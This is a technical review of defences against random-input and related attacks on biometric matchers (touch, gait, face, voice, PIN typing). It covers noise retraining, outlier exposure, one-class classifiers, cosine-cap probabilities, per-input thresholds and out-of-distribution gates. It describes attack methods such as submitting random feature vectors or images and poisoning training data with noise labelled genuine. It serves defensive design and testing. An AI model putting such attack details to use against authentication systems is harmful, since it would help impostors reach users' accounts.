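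A linear SVM has a flat boundary, so it cannot enclose the user's samples, and the size of the smallest region it can accept depends on where those samples lie. If the user's average vector is at the centre of the cube, any flat boundary that accepts it also accepts at least half of the cube, because the cube is symmetrical about its centre, and training with noise cannot change that. If the user's means lie near the ends of many features' ranges, a flat boundary can cut off a small corner around them. This may be why the noise worked well with a linear SVM on gait and touch but not on faces and voice, a difference that Zhao and colleagues do not explain. If a linear model still has a high AR after retraining, switching to another type of classifier is more promising than adding more noise.

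The averages also hide users for whom retraining failed. In the voice system with a random forest, two people remained exposed even though the average AR was 0.00. The noise formula may be part of the reason, because it uses the user's mean on each feature but not how much the samples vary. Two users with the same means get the same kind of noise, even if one has far more varied samples and needs a larger acceptance region. A tester should list every user's AR again after retraining.

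### Adding random images and touch traces

Beta noise was much less effective against attackers who submit raw inputs. The table gives each system's RAR with no defense, with beta noise alone, and with a second kind of noise added. It also gives the EER with no defense and with both kinds of noise.

| Raw input | Classifier | RAR before | RAR, beta noise only | RAR, both kinds | EER before | EER, both kinds |
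|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch traces | Linear SVM | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.325 | 0.345 |
| Touch traces | Radial SVM | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Touch traces | Random forest | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.215 |
| Touch traces | Neural network | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.325 | 0.38 |
| Face images | Linear SVM | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| Face images | Radial SVM | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
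| Face images | Random forest | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Face images | Neural network | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.07 |

Retraining with beta noise alone greatly improved only the random forest on touch traces. The linear SVM accepted slightly more noise images than before.

A classifier retrained on beta-distributed noise can still accept random touch traces. The features of these traces bunch together, as those of noise images do, and occupy less than three millionths of the cube. A beta-distributed vector almost never lands in such a small region, so the classifier can accept the whole bunch without making a training error. Other people's samples do not help either, since Zhao and colleagues found only one overlap, a minute one, between the noise-image region and the regions of enrolled users.

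The remedy is to generate random images or touch traces, pass them through the usual feature extraction and add the results as negative examples. The training set is then divided equally among the user's samples, other people's samples, beta noise and features of random raw inputs. This reduced the RAR to 0.03 or less in all eight systems. A few hundred examples are enough because the features of random inputs cluster tightly in one region.

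The extra step raised the EER by 0.005 to 0.01 in five of the eight systems, compared with beta noise alone. The total increase over the undefended systems was largest for touch with a neural network, where refusals of genuine samples rose from 32.5 to 38 per cent. For faces with a linear SVM, they rose by half, from 5 to 7.5 per cent. The radial SVMs showed no increase on either biometric.

The random inputs for training and testing came from the same generator, so the results in the table may not extend to other kinds of input. An attacker might submit smooth colour gradients or nearly black images, whose features could cluster in another region where the classifier has no examples. Garcia and colleagues had earlier proposed a similarly specific defence, training on images with randomly altered pixels. Beta noise is more general in one way, because it works on feature vectors and does not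 depend on the biometric.

### Choices that the 2020 study leaves open

Zhao and colleagues tested only one noise formula, in one amount. They did not compare it with uniform noise, which would match the attack exactly, or explain why they set b to 0.5. In their results, training on beta noise protected against uniform vectors, which is some evidence that the noise need not match the attack. But an attacker who suspects this defence can draw from another distribution. For example, a vector with every feature close to the middle of its range is unlike almost all beta noise, and a million uniform draws would almost certainly not include one. A tester should therefore try several distributions on the retrained classifier.

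The face data contain an average of 447 images per person, of which 70 per cent went into training, so each user's classifier had only about 310 noise vectors in a space of 512 dimensions. This was still enough for the random forest. More noise would probably not have helped the linear SVM on faces, for the geometric reason above.

Adding noise also upsets the equal balance of positive and negative examples. With beta noise there are two negatives for every positive, and with raw inputs as well there are three. The error rates remain valid, because the FRR and the FPR each describe only one class. The cause of the improvement is less certain, however, because Zhao and colleagues did not test extra negatives from other people. Such negatives would lie in the same crowded region as the existing ones, so they probably would not produce a fall as large as the one from 0.78 to 0.00, but the change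 of balance may have contributed to the smaller improvements.

Beta noise depends on the user's feature means, so the system has to generate it at every enrolment and whenever it updates the user's samples. This noise enlarges the training set by half, and adding raw inputs as well brings the set to twice its original size. The features of random raw inputs are the same for every user, so an operator can compute them once and reuse them until the feature extractor changes. A system that already trains a classifier for each user can easily handle the extra work.

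Someone with access to the training data could use the same method to weaken the system. Adding beta noise labelled "genuine" would train the classifier to accept it, and Zhao and colleagues expect that the acceptance region could then grow to nearly the whole feature space. They did not test this attack, which requires far more access than a random-input attacker has. An operator can guard against it by measuring the AR after every retraining, since a handful of random vectors would be enough to detect an acceptance region that large.

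### Artificial impostors for touch authentication

A different approach is to generate negatives that resemble real people's input. Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *GANTouch*, did this for touchscreen swipes with generative adversarial networks. Such a network trains two parts against each other, one to produce artificial samples and the other to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained one network to imitate the user's swipes and another to imitate other people's, then added each network's output to the matching class. They tried between 100 and 1,000 artificial swipes and chose 250, which gave the lowest validation error.

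They tested four types of classifier on 117 people, running 10,000 uniformly random vectors against each model. On average, the classifiers accepted 21.5 per cent of the random vectors without the artificial swipes and 12.5 per cent with them. The abstract describes these figures as increases in the false accept rate, but the ranges in the results suggest they are the rates themselves. The false reject rate was between 2.9 and 4.5 per cent for all the classifiers, with or without the artificial swipes, so the improvement had little effect on genuine users.

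An AR of 12.5 per cent is still high. Zhao and colleagues used beta noise to reduce the AR of every touch system to 3 per cent or less. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the studies used different data and Agrawal and colleagues based each decision on five swipes, not one. But the higher AR is to be expected, because artificial impostors that resemble real people fall mostly where real people's samples already are and leave much of the empty space uncovered.

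Training with artificial swipes as negative examples also helps against attackers who know how people usually swipe. Agrawal and colleagues built attack vectors from the averages and spreads of swipes in other data sets. The undefended classifiers accepted 27.5 per cent of these vectors, a higher share than of the uniform vectors, and adding the artificial swipes to training reduced this to 14 per cent. Zhao and colleagues did not test beta noise against such an attack. A designer could reasonably use both kinds of negatives, since they cover different parts of the feature space, but neither study tried the combination.

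### Does training on one kind of outlier protect against others?

Outside biometrics, researchers have studied a similar method since 2018 under the name "outlier exposure". It trains a classifier on its normal data together with a collection of unrelated inputs, the outliers, in the hope that it will also learn to recognise outliers of other kinds. The training minimises

E[CE(f(x), y)] + λ E[CE(f(x′), u)]

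Here x is a normal input, y is its correct class, and x′ is an outlier. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from a target. The target u gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight given to outliers.

In a verification system with two classes, a target of equal probabilities gives noise a score of 0.5, which is not clearly a rejection. Zhao and colleagues instead label the noise as "not this user", which is a clearer target. Their method is closer to a variant that gives outliers their own class, and the evidence on that variant is mixed.

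In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They conclude that an outlier class works only if the training outliers resemble those the system will meet later.

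Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, got much better results with a classifier for apple leaf diseases, using 1,600 varied photographs as the outlier class. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of leaf images, the classifier accepted practically no pictures of cars or textures and only 0.1 per cent of pictures of flowers, although none of these had been in the training set. Its accuracy on leaves was 94.4 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent for the ordinary classifier. Standard outlier exposure with the same photographs accepted 55 per cent of the cars, 28 per cent of the textures and 85 per cent of the flowers.

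The variety of the outliers probably explains much of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues used two kinds of object and Shah used a broad collection. Leaf photographs are also very alike, so almost any other picture is very different from them. One person's biometric samples are also very alike compared with random noise, so the apple-leaf result is the more encouraging comparison for random-input attacks. It is a poor comparison for attacks that use other people's faces or swipes, which are much more similar to the user's samples.

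Touch traces and gait recordings are time series, meaning sequences of measurements over time. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) studied 158 time-series data sets in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained models with outliers from different types of source than the normal data and tested them with outliers from the same type, then did the reverse. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of normal data, standard outlier exposure still let through 69 to 76 per cent of the test outliers. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers did better on outliers from the same type of source as the normal data, letting through 63 to 67 per cent.

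A model trained simply to separate normal data from outliers accepted only 3 to 17 per cent of them. It also used a different score, based on an input's distance from the training data, which may be the main reason for the low rate. Lunardi and colleagues' own distance-based method did well without training on outliers. Adding outliers to its training slightly improved three of four results but worsened the fourth, raising the share of outliers accepted from 3.3 to 4.2 per cent. It also lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on normal data, from 82.5 to 79.1 on one group of data sets and from 81.7 to 80.7 on the other.

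The pattern is similar for photographs. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared many methods on outlier sets that were absent from training, again with 95 per cent of normal images accepted. On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, standard outlier exposure reduced the share of outliers accepted from 52 to 14 per cent, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.3 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, it reduced the share only from 75 to 62 per cent, while a distance score that needed no outliers reduced it to 50 per cent. The paper's own method, which models the features of normal images and outliers separately and compares how well each model fits, accepted the fewest outliers on both datasets, 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 36 per cent on ImageNet.

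Pure noise seems to be a weak substitute for real outliers when the test outliers are real images. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector for CIFAR-10 scored 64.4 after training on Gaussian noise and 87.3 after training on real photographs, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Retraining with noise should therefore not count as protection against master faces or other inputs that resemble people. More structured noise may generalize better. For laser scanners, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses Perlin noise, which varies smoothly from point to point, and argues that training outliers should be diverse and not correspond to any one class of object.

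The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that no finite training procedure can guarantee the detection of every outlier. This matters less for an interface that takes feature vectors. The range of each feature is known, so a designer can generate the expected attack and measure how well the classifier resists it. Raw inputs are harder because there are endless ways to generate a random image. A designer who relies on retraining to defend an interface that takes raw inputs should train on several kinds of random input and keep at least one other kind for testing.

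The same literature suggests that a retrained classifier may reject more genuine users than the 2020 figures indicate. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a model's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on normal images that had changed, for example through blur, noise or a different source. The biometric equivalent would be a genuine user in poor light, with a cold or on a new phone. Zhao and colleagues drew their training and test samples from the same data sets, so their EERs are little guide to performance in such conditions. Before deploying a retrained classifier, an operator should measure its FRR on samples that genuine users gave on other days and other devices.

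## Choosing a matcher that accepts only a small region

A binary classifier retrained to reject particular kinds of noise may still accept inputs from empty regions of the feature space that the noise did not cover. A designer can instead choose a matcher that accepts only points close to the user's own samples. Such a matcher rejects the rest of the space without needing any examples from it. But it makes little or no use of other people's samples, so it may be worse at telling similar people apart.

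### Distance and cosine matchers

The acceptance region of a distance matcher is a ball around the user's template, with the threshold as its radius. A larger radius lowers the false rejection rate (FRR) and increases the region's volume.

Face recognition systems usually compare directions instead, using the cosine similarity of a new vector x and the template t:

cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

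The cosine of the angle between x and the template is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The system accepts x if the cosine is at least τ, so a higher threshold is stricter. The length of x makes no difference, so the acceptance region is a cone around the template.

Zhao and colleagues compared a cosine matcher with the two kinds of SVM and a random forest on simulated data from 50 users with 50 features each. The matcher's template was the average of the user's training samples. Its AR was close to zero, unlike those of the three classifiers, but its EER was higher.

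One likely reason for the higher EER is that a classifier can learn to rely on the features that separate this user from others, while a cosine matcher applies the same formula to everyone. The simulated features were also poorly suited to cosine matching. They averaged about 0.2, so all the vectors pointed in roughly the same direction. Even a uniformly random vector has a cosine of about 0.83 with such a template, which leaves only a narrow range of useful thresholds. The error rates changed so quickly that the researchers had to test 1,000 thresholds instead of their usual 100.

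Cosine similarity works well on the features of modern face recognition networks because training pulls images of the same person towards one direction and pushes different people apart. The loss of accuracy in the simulation is therefore a poor predictor of the loss in face recognition.

### The chance that a random face vector passes

*Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail about one face system to calculate its acceptance region exactly. The system uses ArcFace, a widely used network that turns a face into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. On IJB-B, a public benchmark, a cosine threshold of 0.448 gave a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

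Vectors of length 1 form the surface of a sphere, and the accepted ones form a cap centred on the template. A cosine of 0.448 corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, which sounds generous. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the cap would cover 28 per cent of the surface. In d dimensions, the share is

μ(τ, d) = ½ I(1 − τ²; (d − 1)/2, ½)

where I(x; a, b) is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software provides. For this system,

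μ(0.448, 512) = ½ I(0.7993; 255.5, 0.5) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻²⁷

An attacker who submitted a million random vectors per second would need about six trillion years on average. The cap is so small because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to right angles with each other. The cosine between a random vector and the template has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, so the threshold is ten standard deviations away. (A normal approximation gives a figure about 350 times too large, so the exact formula is worth using.)

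The table gives the same calculation for two looser thresholds that Ji and colleagues list.

| Cosine threshold | False match rate | Chance that a random unit vector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.448 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.391 | about 1 in 50,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.319 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

An operator can therefore loosen the threshold to help genuine users without any practical risk from random vectors, but if it is too loose, the system will accept too many other people's faces. At 0.391, the system refused 5.7 per cent of the 10,270 genuine pairs in the benchmark. At 0.448, it would refuse at least as many.

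An attacker with some knowledge of face features could do better than this. Ji and colleagues found that 269 of the 512 dimensions contain 95 per cent of the variation between people. If the attacker drew random directions only within those dimensions, and the template also lay entirely within them, the chance of success would be μ(0.448, 269), or about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁵. That is a trillion times higher than before, but the attacker would still need about 200 trillion attempts.

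The calculation assumes that features can be negative as well as positive, as they are in ArcFace. A developer who first rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 loses most of the protection, because vectors with only positive entries point in broadly similar directions. Two uniformly random vectors of this kind have a cosine of about 0.75, so a threshold of 0.448 would accept nearly all such pairs.

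### Random images still need their own test

The cap formula applies to an attacker who can submit feature vectors, but not to one who submits random images, whose features clustered tightly in the FaceNet experiments.

If a cosine matcher receives such images and their features all point in nearly the same direction, the images will pass for every user whose template is within 63 degrees of that direction and fail for everyone else. A user's RAR could then be close to 1 even though the cap around their template covers almost none of the sphere.

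The volume of the cap doesn't show whether any template lies so close to the noise, though this may be unlikely. A network trained only on faces has not been trained to place noise far from them. A tester can check this by running several kinds of random image through the network and recording the highest cosine with any enrolled template. The test takes little computation, and anyone who changes the network should repeat it.

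### Enclosing the user's samples

Touch and gait systems often use hand-designed features, for which a single template and a fixed distance may work poorly. Qiao, Zhai and Wang (2025) note in *Contrastive Learning for Continuous Touch-Based Authentication* that most existing touch systems use binary classifiers. An alternative is a one-class classifier, which learns the shape of the user's own samples and rejects anything outside it.

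The most direct method is to find the smallest ball that contains the samples. One unusual sample can make the ball much larger, so a practical version leaves out a chosen share of them. Leaving out more samples shrinks the ball and raises the FRR. Features need a common scale first, or the one with the largest numbers will determine the radius.

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (2001) describe in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, also fits a ball but lets samples fall outside it at a price. It chooses the centre c and radius r that minimise

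r² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖uᵢ − c‖² ≤ r² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here uᵢ is a training sample and ξᵢ measures how far it lies outside the ball. The parameter C sets the penalty for leaving samples outside. If C is small, the ball shrinks and the FRR rises. In the solution, every sample has a weight between 0 and C, the weights add up to 1, and any sample outside the ball has weight C. At most 1/C samples can therefore lie outside. Kernel functions, which replace the dot product of two vectors with another measure of similarity, allow more flexible shapes than a ball.

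A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, a similarity measure that falls toward zero with distance, is equivalent to SVDD with the same kernel. Its parameter ν limits the share of training samples that can fall outside the boundary, and the kernel's width determines how closely the boundary follows the samples. A linear kernel may be less secure, because the SVM then separates the samples from the origin with a flat boundary and accepts everything beyond it, which could be a large part of the cube.

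A Gaussian model fits a multivariate normal distribution to the samples and accepts points where the density exceeds a threshold. The acceptance region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, whose shape reflects correlations between features. The designer usually sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the training samples falls below it. Raising that share shrinks the ellipsoid and increases the FRR.

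Local outlier factor (LOF) does not assume that the user's samples form any particular overall shape. It compares how densely the samples lie around a new point with how densely they lie around that point's nearest neighbours, and treats the point as an outlier if its own area is much sparser. The main parameter is the ratio at which the system rejects a point. A stricter ratio shrinks the accepted region but rejects more genuine users.

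### A one-class region can still be too large

Zhao and colleagues expected one-class methods to have a small acceptance region (AR) if they work like distance matchers, but left testing this to future work. They also warned that the AR might still be large for users whose samples vary widely.

A calculation for an enclosing ball supports the warning. Suppose a user has 24 independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, a ball containing 95 per cent of the user's samples has a radius of about 0.60 and fills about 10⁻⁸ of the cube of possible inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the radius doubles to 1.2 and the ball contains about 6 per cent of the cube, so an attacker would need about 15 random vectors on average to get one accepted. With several hundred features, the same spread would be harmless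 because almost all random vectors would fall outside the ball.

The designer should therefore measure every user's AR for a one-class matcher too. In 2001, Tax and Duin proposed a related procedure that generates uniformly random objects to help choose a one-class classifier's settings. The procedure suits a phone that holds only its owner's data, because it requires no samples from other people. The designer can plot the AR against the FRR for different settings and use the plot to choose among the settings.

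### What one-class methods cost genuine users

One-class methods can be as accurate as classifiers that also train on other people's data. *Continuous Authentication Using One-class Classifiers and their Fusion* (2017) reports similar error rates for a one-class SVM and LOF, and both did better than four of the eight multi-class classifiers tested. Combining several one-class classifiers did not significantly improve the results.

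*BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent figures for touch. The system combines the pattern that a finger leaves on a phone's touch sensor with readings from the motion sensors. Neural networks reduce each press to 320 features, and a one-class classifier for each user decides whether to accept it. Each of the 38 participants made 400 thumb presses. Data from 15 participants trained the networks, and the other 23 enrolled as users. The EER was 0.27 per cent with a one-class SVM, 0.78 per cent with LOF and 1.33 per cent with an isolation forest, a method that measures how quickly random splits of the data separate a point from the rest.

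At an equal error rate (EER) of 0.27 per cent, the system refuses about one genuine press in 370. That figure comes from a controlled study of seated people. In smaller tests with eight people, the EER was 1.24 per cent with wet fingers and 1.48 per cent while walking. The EER also rose with time since enrolment, from 0.27 per cent in the first week to between 0.53 and 1.08 per cent over the next four weeks. These rates are still low, but the highest is more than five times the original 0.27 per cent.

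Each classifier in this system is trained only on its own user's samples, but the networks that compute the features were trained on data from 15 other people. The training on other people's data probably accounts for much of the accuracy. A designer who has such data can use it to train the feature extractor and still give each user a closed acceptance region.

Wassenaar (2025), in *Behavioural Biometrics for PIN Authentication*, obtained much higher error rates with simpler features. Nine people repeatedly typed the same five-digit PIN on their phones, and the system checked 24 features, including timing, touch position and touch area. Each profile was trained on 80 per cent of one person's entries. The table gives the results on the remaining entries, and the averages weight every user equally. The last column is the highest share of one person's entries that another person's profile accepted.

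| Method and setting | Average FRR | Highest FRR | Average FPR | Highest FPR for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 5% of samples left out | 15% | 23% | 2.3% | 69% |
| SVDD, C = 0.05 | 27% | 44% | 1.9% | 62% |
| SVDD, C = 16/number of training samples | 13% | 22% | 2.6% | 75% |
| Gaussian, 5% of samples left out | 31% | 61% | 1.2% | 53% |
| Gaussian, 10% of samples left out | 40% | 68% | 0.2% | 9% |

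The two SVDD rows show that using the same C for everyone can raise the FRR for people with few training samples. With C at 0.05, up to 20 training samples may lie outside the ball. That is under 5 per cent of the samples for the person with 447, but about 40 per cent for the person with 49. The first person's FRR was 6 per cent and the second's was 43 per cent. Setting C to 16 divided by each person's number of training samples limits the share outside the ball to one in 16 for everyone, and it halved the average FRR.

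A shortage of samples affected the Gaussian model most. With 24 features it must estimate 300 variances and covariances, and five of the nine people had fewer than 90 training samples. With 5 per cent of samples left out, the system refused 39 to 61 per cent of those five people's genuine entries, compared with 7 to 16 per cent for the other four. Leaving out the touch-area features reduced one person's FRR from about 53 to 27 per cent, but that person's profile then accepted 11 per cent of another user's entries, up from none.

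In every row, the highest FPR comes from the same two people, who evidently type in similar ways. Wassenaar reduced it to 4 per cent by choosing C separately for each user, but the person whose profile was too loose then had an FRR of 27 per cent. This tuning also used other people's entries, which a phone building the profile by itself would not have.

Of these studies, only the simulation by Zhao and colleagues reports an AR. Wassenaar measured FPRs on other users who typed the same PIN. Ling and colleagues tested artificial fingers, people who imitated the user's touch, and attackers who pressed an unresisting victim's finger to the screen. Their system accepted less than 1 per cent of each. Neither study tested random data, so neither can confirm that its matcher would reject it.

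### A separate threshold for each input

One input can fall into the acceptance regions of many templates even when each region is small. Inuma and colleagues addressed this with a matcher that limits the wolf attack probability, which is the highest success rate, averaged over users, that any single input can achieve. The matcher calculates a threshold for each input instead of using one for the whole system.

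For an input with feature vector s, let Pₛ(x) be the share of users' templates at a distance of less than x from s. The designer chooses a limit δ, and the threshold is

τₛ = the largest x for which Pₛ(x) < δ

The system accepts s as a given user if that user's template is closer than τₛ. With 1,000 templates and δ = 0.01, τₛ is the distance to the tenth-nearest template, so the system accepts a claim only if the claimed user's template is among the nine nearest to s.

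The proof that this works is short. By construction, any feature vector s matches a share Pₛ(τₛ) of templates, which is below δ. A physical sample w, such as a finger or a mask, may produce different feature vectors on different occasions because of sensor noise. Its acceptance rate averaged over users is

Σₛ Pr[w produces s] × Pₛ(τₛ)

This is a weighted average of numbers all below δ, so it is also below δ. The argument holds for every possible w, including artificial ones, so the wolf attack probability is below δ.

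If the distances from s to the templates follow a normal distribution with mean mₛ and standard deviation σₛ, the rule becomes a simple formula:

τₛ = mₛ + α σₛ

The same α applies to every input, so each input matches a share Φ(α) of the templates, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, α = −3.09 gives a share of 0.001. A wolf therefore has no better chance of success than an ordinary sample.

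A fixed threshold can let one input match far more templates than another. Suppose two inputs both have a mean distance of 0.5 from the templates, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. With a fixed threshold of 0.4, the first matches 0.04 per cent of templates and the second 2.3 per cent, about 50 times as many. If each threshold is instead set 3.09 standard deviations below the mean (α = −3.09), the thresholds are 0.407 and 0.346, and both inputs match 0.1 per cent.

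Iris recognition has long used a version of this rule. John Daugman's matcher compares two codes of 2,048 bits and measures the share that differ, ignoring bits that are hidden, for example by an eyelid. With k usable bits, its threshold is ½ + α′/√k, where α′ is negative, so the match must be closer when fewer bits are available. Inuma and colleagues show that this is a special case of their rule. The special case assumes that all bits are independent and equally informative. Real iris bits don't meet this assumption, so an attacker who knows the true distributions might still find a wolf.

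Because the rule adjusts the threshold to the input, it can accept a random vector that is far from every template and that a fixed threshold would reject. In the example with 1,000 templates, such a vector would still match the nine nearest ones. Under the normal formula, random vectors pass at the rate δ, which may be far higher than the 10⁻²⁷ rate of a fixed cosine threshold. A designer can avoid this by using the stricter of τₛ and a fixed threshold. Making a threshold stricter never adds acceptances, so the guarantee still holds.

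The guarantee is also an average over users, so one person's AR could be well above δ if their template is among the nearest to a great many inputs. The theorem doesn't limit the FRR either. Genuine users in a crowded part of the feature space will get strict thresholds and be refused more often, but Inuma and colleagues don't report how often.

The main practical obstacle is that the designer has to know Pₛ for every input an attacker might submit. Inuma and colleagues suggest collecting enough templates from each user to estimate the distributions and then searching for the threshold, but acknowledge that this may be difficult. A direct count needs far more than 1/δ templates, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 would require well over 100,000 people. The normal formula needs fewer, but it relies on the extreme tail of a distribution that may not be exactly normal, and an attacker would look for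 the inputs where the formula is most wrong. The system must also compare each input with many other people's templates, or with a good model of them. That may be feasible on a server with a large database, but a phone that stores only its owner's template would have to store such a model too.

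## Refusing inputs that are unlike the training data

Some matchers accept random vectors that are far from every enrolled person's samples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) gate guards against this by checking whether an input looks like biometric data at all, before any decision about identity. It computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a cutoff κ:

if s(x) ≥ κ, pass x to the matcher; if s(x) < κ, refuse it

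An out-of-distribution gate applies the same check to every user, whereas a one-class classifier is specific to one user. If G is the set of inputs that pass the gate and A is a user's acceptance region, an attacker's random vector has to land in both. The chance of success on one attempt falls from Vol(A) to Vol(A ∩ G), which cannot exceed either volume. A gate therefore never makes the attack easier, and an operator can add one without retraining any user's model. But it rejects any genuine sample outside G, however good the matcher is.

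The check that rejects unusual inputs has to run behind the interface that the attacker can reach. If a phone app checks image quality and the server then accepts any feature vector, an attacker who sends vectors directly to the server bypasses the app's check.

### What a gate can measure

The checks that need the least computation work on the raw input, such as face detection or a quality check that refuses images that are too dark or blurred. The other common checks compute a score from the network's features or outputs. In the table, z is the feature vector and a "class" is one of the people in the training data.

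| Score | Formula | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest value over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(z − μ_c) | the mean μ_c of each class and the covariance Σ of the features |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training sample | the features of all training samples |
| Softmax confidence | largest value over c of exp(ℓ_c) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ) | the classifier's output ℓ_c for each class |
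| Energy | −log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c) | the same outputs |
| Embedding norm | ‖z‖ | features before any scaling to length 1 |

For the two distances and the energy, a high value means an unfamiliar input, so the gate reverses the sign.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the mean in units of the data's spread, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where genuine samples hardly vary. The small constant λ keeps the matrix inverse stable. Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the system has to store other people's features and search them at every attempt.

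The embedding norm is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs because they tend to have shorter feature vectors. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, attribute this to training, which pushes the classes as far apart as possible and so moves familiar inputs, but not unfamiliar ones, away from the origin. A face network that scales every vector to length 1 discards this information.

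Liu and Qin also found that no existing detector ranked in the top three on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image datasets. A designer should therefore compare several detection scores on the system's own data.

A rough calculation shows when a Mahalanobis gate is enough for an interface that takes feature vectors. Suppose a system has 512 independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across all users. The squared distance of a genuine sample from the mean averages 512, and 99 per cent of genuine samples are below about 589. A uniformly random vector averages 512 × (1/12)/0.1², or about 4,270, with a standard deviation of about 170. A cutoff at 589 would reject practically all such random vectors.

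The same gate would be much weaker for touch. With 27 features and a standard deviation of 0.2, a cutoff that passes 99 per cent of genuine samples also passes about 17 per cent of random vectors. The gate must accept samples from every user, so its acceptance region is larger than any one user's.

### Why the classifier's confidence misleads

Softmax confidence needs no extra computation, but it only compares the classes with each other, so an input unlike any of them can still score high. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between the two outputs. In a linear classifier, d is proportional to the distance from the boundary. A typical genuine sample with d = 3 gets a confidence of 95 per cent. A random vector ten times as far from the boundary has d = 30, and its confidence is within one part in a trillion of 100 per cent.

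Deep networks' confidence can be unpredictable on inputs unlike their training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on the same toy problem and found that confidence in a range with no training data could be high or low, depending on the network. Confidence was reliably low only for ambiguous inputs, where the training data supported more than one class. A gate that rejects low-confidence inputs might therefore refuse a genuine user who resembles someone else and let noise through.

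Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class's features after training and used the combined density to score how familiar an input is. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen outlier. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as outliers, the density score reached 97.9 per cent and a softmax score reached 94.4 per cent. Classification accuracy was 96.0 per cent in both cases.

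Density and distance scores fail if the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. In another experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, two older types of network gave pictures of clothing much the same feature densities as handwritten digits. To keep the features of different inputs distinct, they limit how much each layer can stretch its input and use connections that skip layers. This requires retraining the feature extractor, which an operator who buys one from a supplier usually can't do.

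### Feature space singularity

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, base a gate on where unfamiliar inputs end up. They observed that a trained network gives such inputs features that lie close together, around a point F* that they call the singularity. The score is the distance from that point:

FSSD(x) = ‖F(x) − F*‖

A small distance means an unfamiliar input, the reverse of the Mahalanobis rule.

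Their explanation starts with the untrained network. With random initial weights, most common architectures give nearly the same features to every image. Training then changes the weights θ step by step to reduce the loss on the training images xₘ, and the features of any image x move at the rate

dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ, where Θ(x, xₘ) = (∂F(x)/∂θ)(∂F(xₘ)/∂θ)ᵀ

Here gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xₘ. It does not depend on x, so differences in speed come from Θ. Θ is large if a change of weights that moves the features of xₘ also moves those of x, so it measures how similar the two images are. During training, the features of an image that resembles the training data move with those of the training data, while the features of an image unlike any of it stay near the common starting point.

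Huang and colleagues observed this in a small network as it learned handwritten digits. At the start of training, the network's features for digits and for clothing pictures were indistinguishable. The digit features soon moved away from F*, while the clothing features stayed near it.

The full algorithm runs on several layers of the network, because early layers respond to texture and later ones to content:

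1. Generate images with every pixel uniformly random and run them through the trained network. The average of their features in layer k is the estimate of F*ₖ.
2. Change each pixel of the test image by a small amount ε, in the direction that increases its distance from F*ₖ. Familiar images respond more strongly to this, which widens the gap.
3. Measure the distance of the changed image from F*ₖ.
4. Add up the distances from all layers, with a weight for each, and refuse the image if the total is below the cutoff.

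Two of their tests used faces. In one, they trained a network on web photographs of celebrities and used video frames, which are generally lower in quality, as the outliers. In the other, they trained the network on sharp photographs and used blurry ones as the outliers. The table gives the AUROC and the share of outliers that pass when the cutoff accepts 80 per cent of familiar images.

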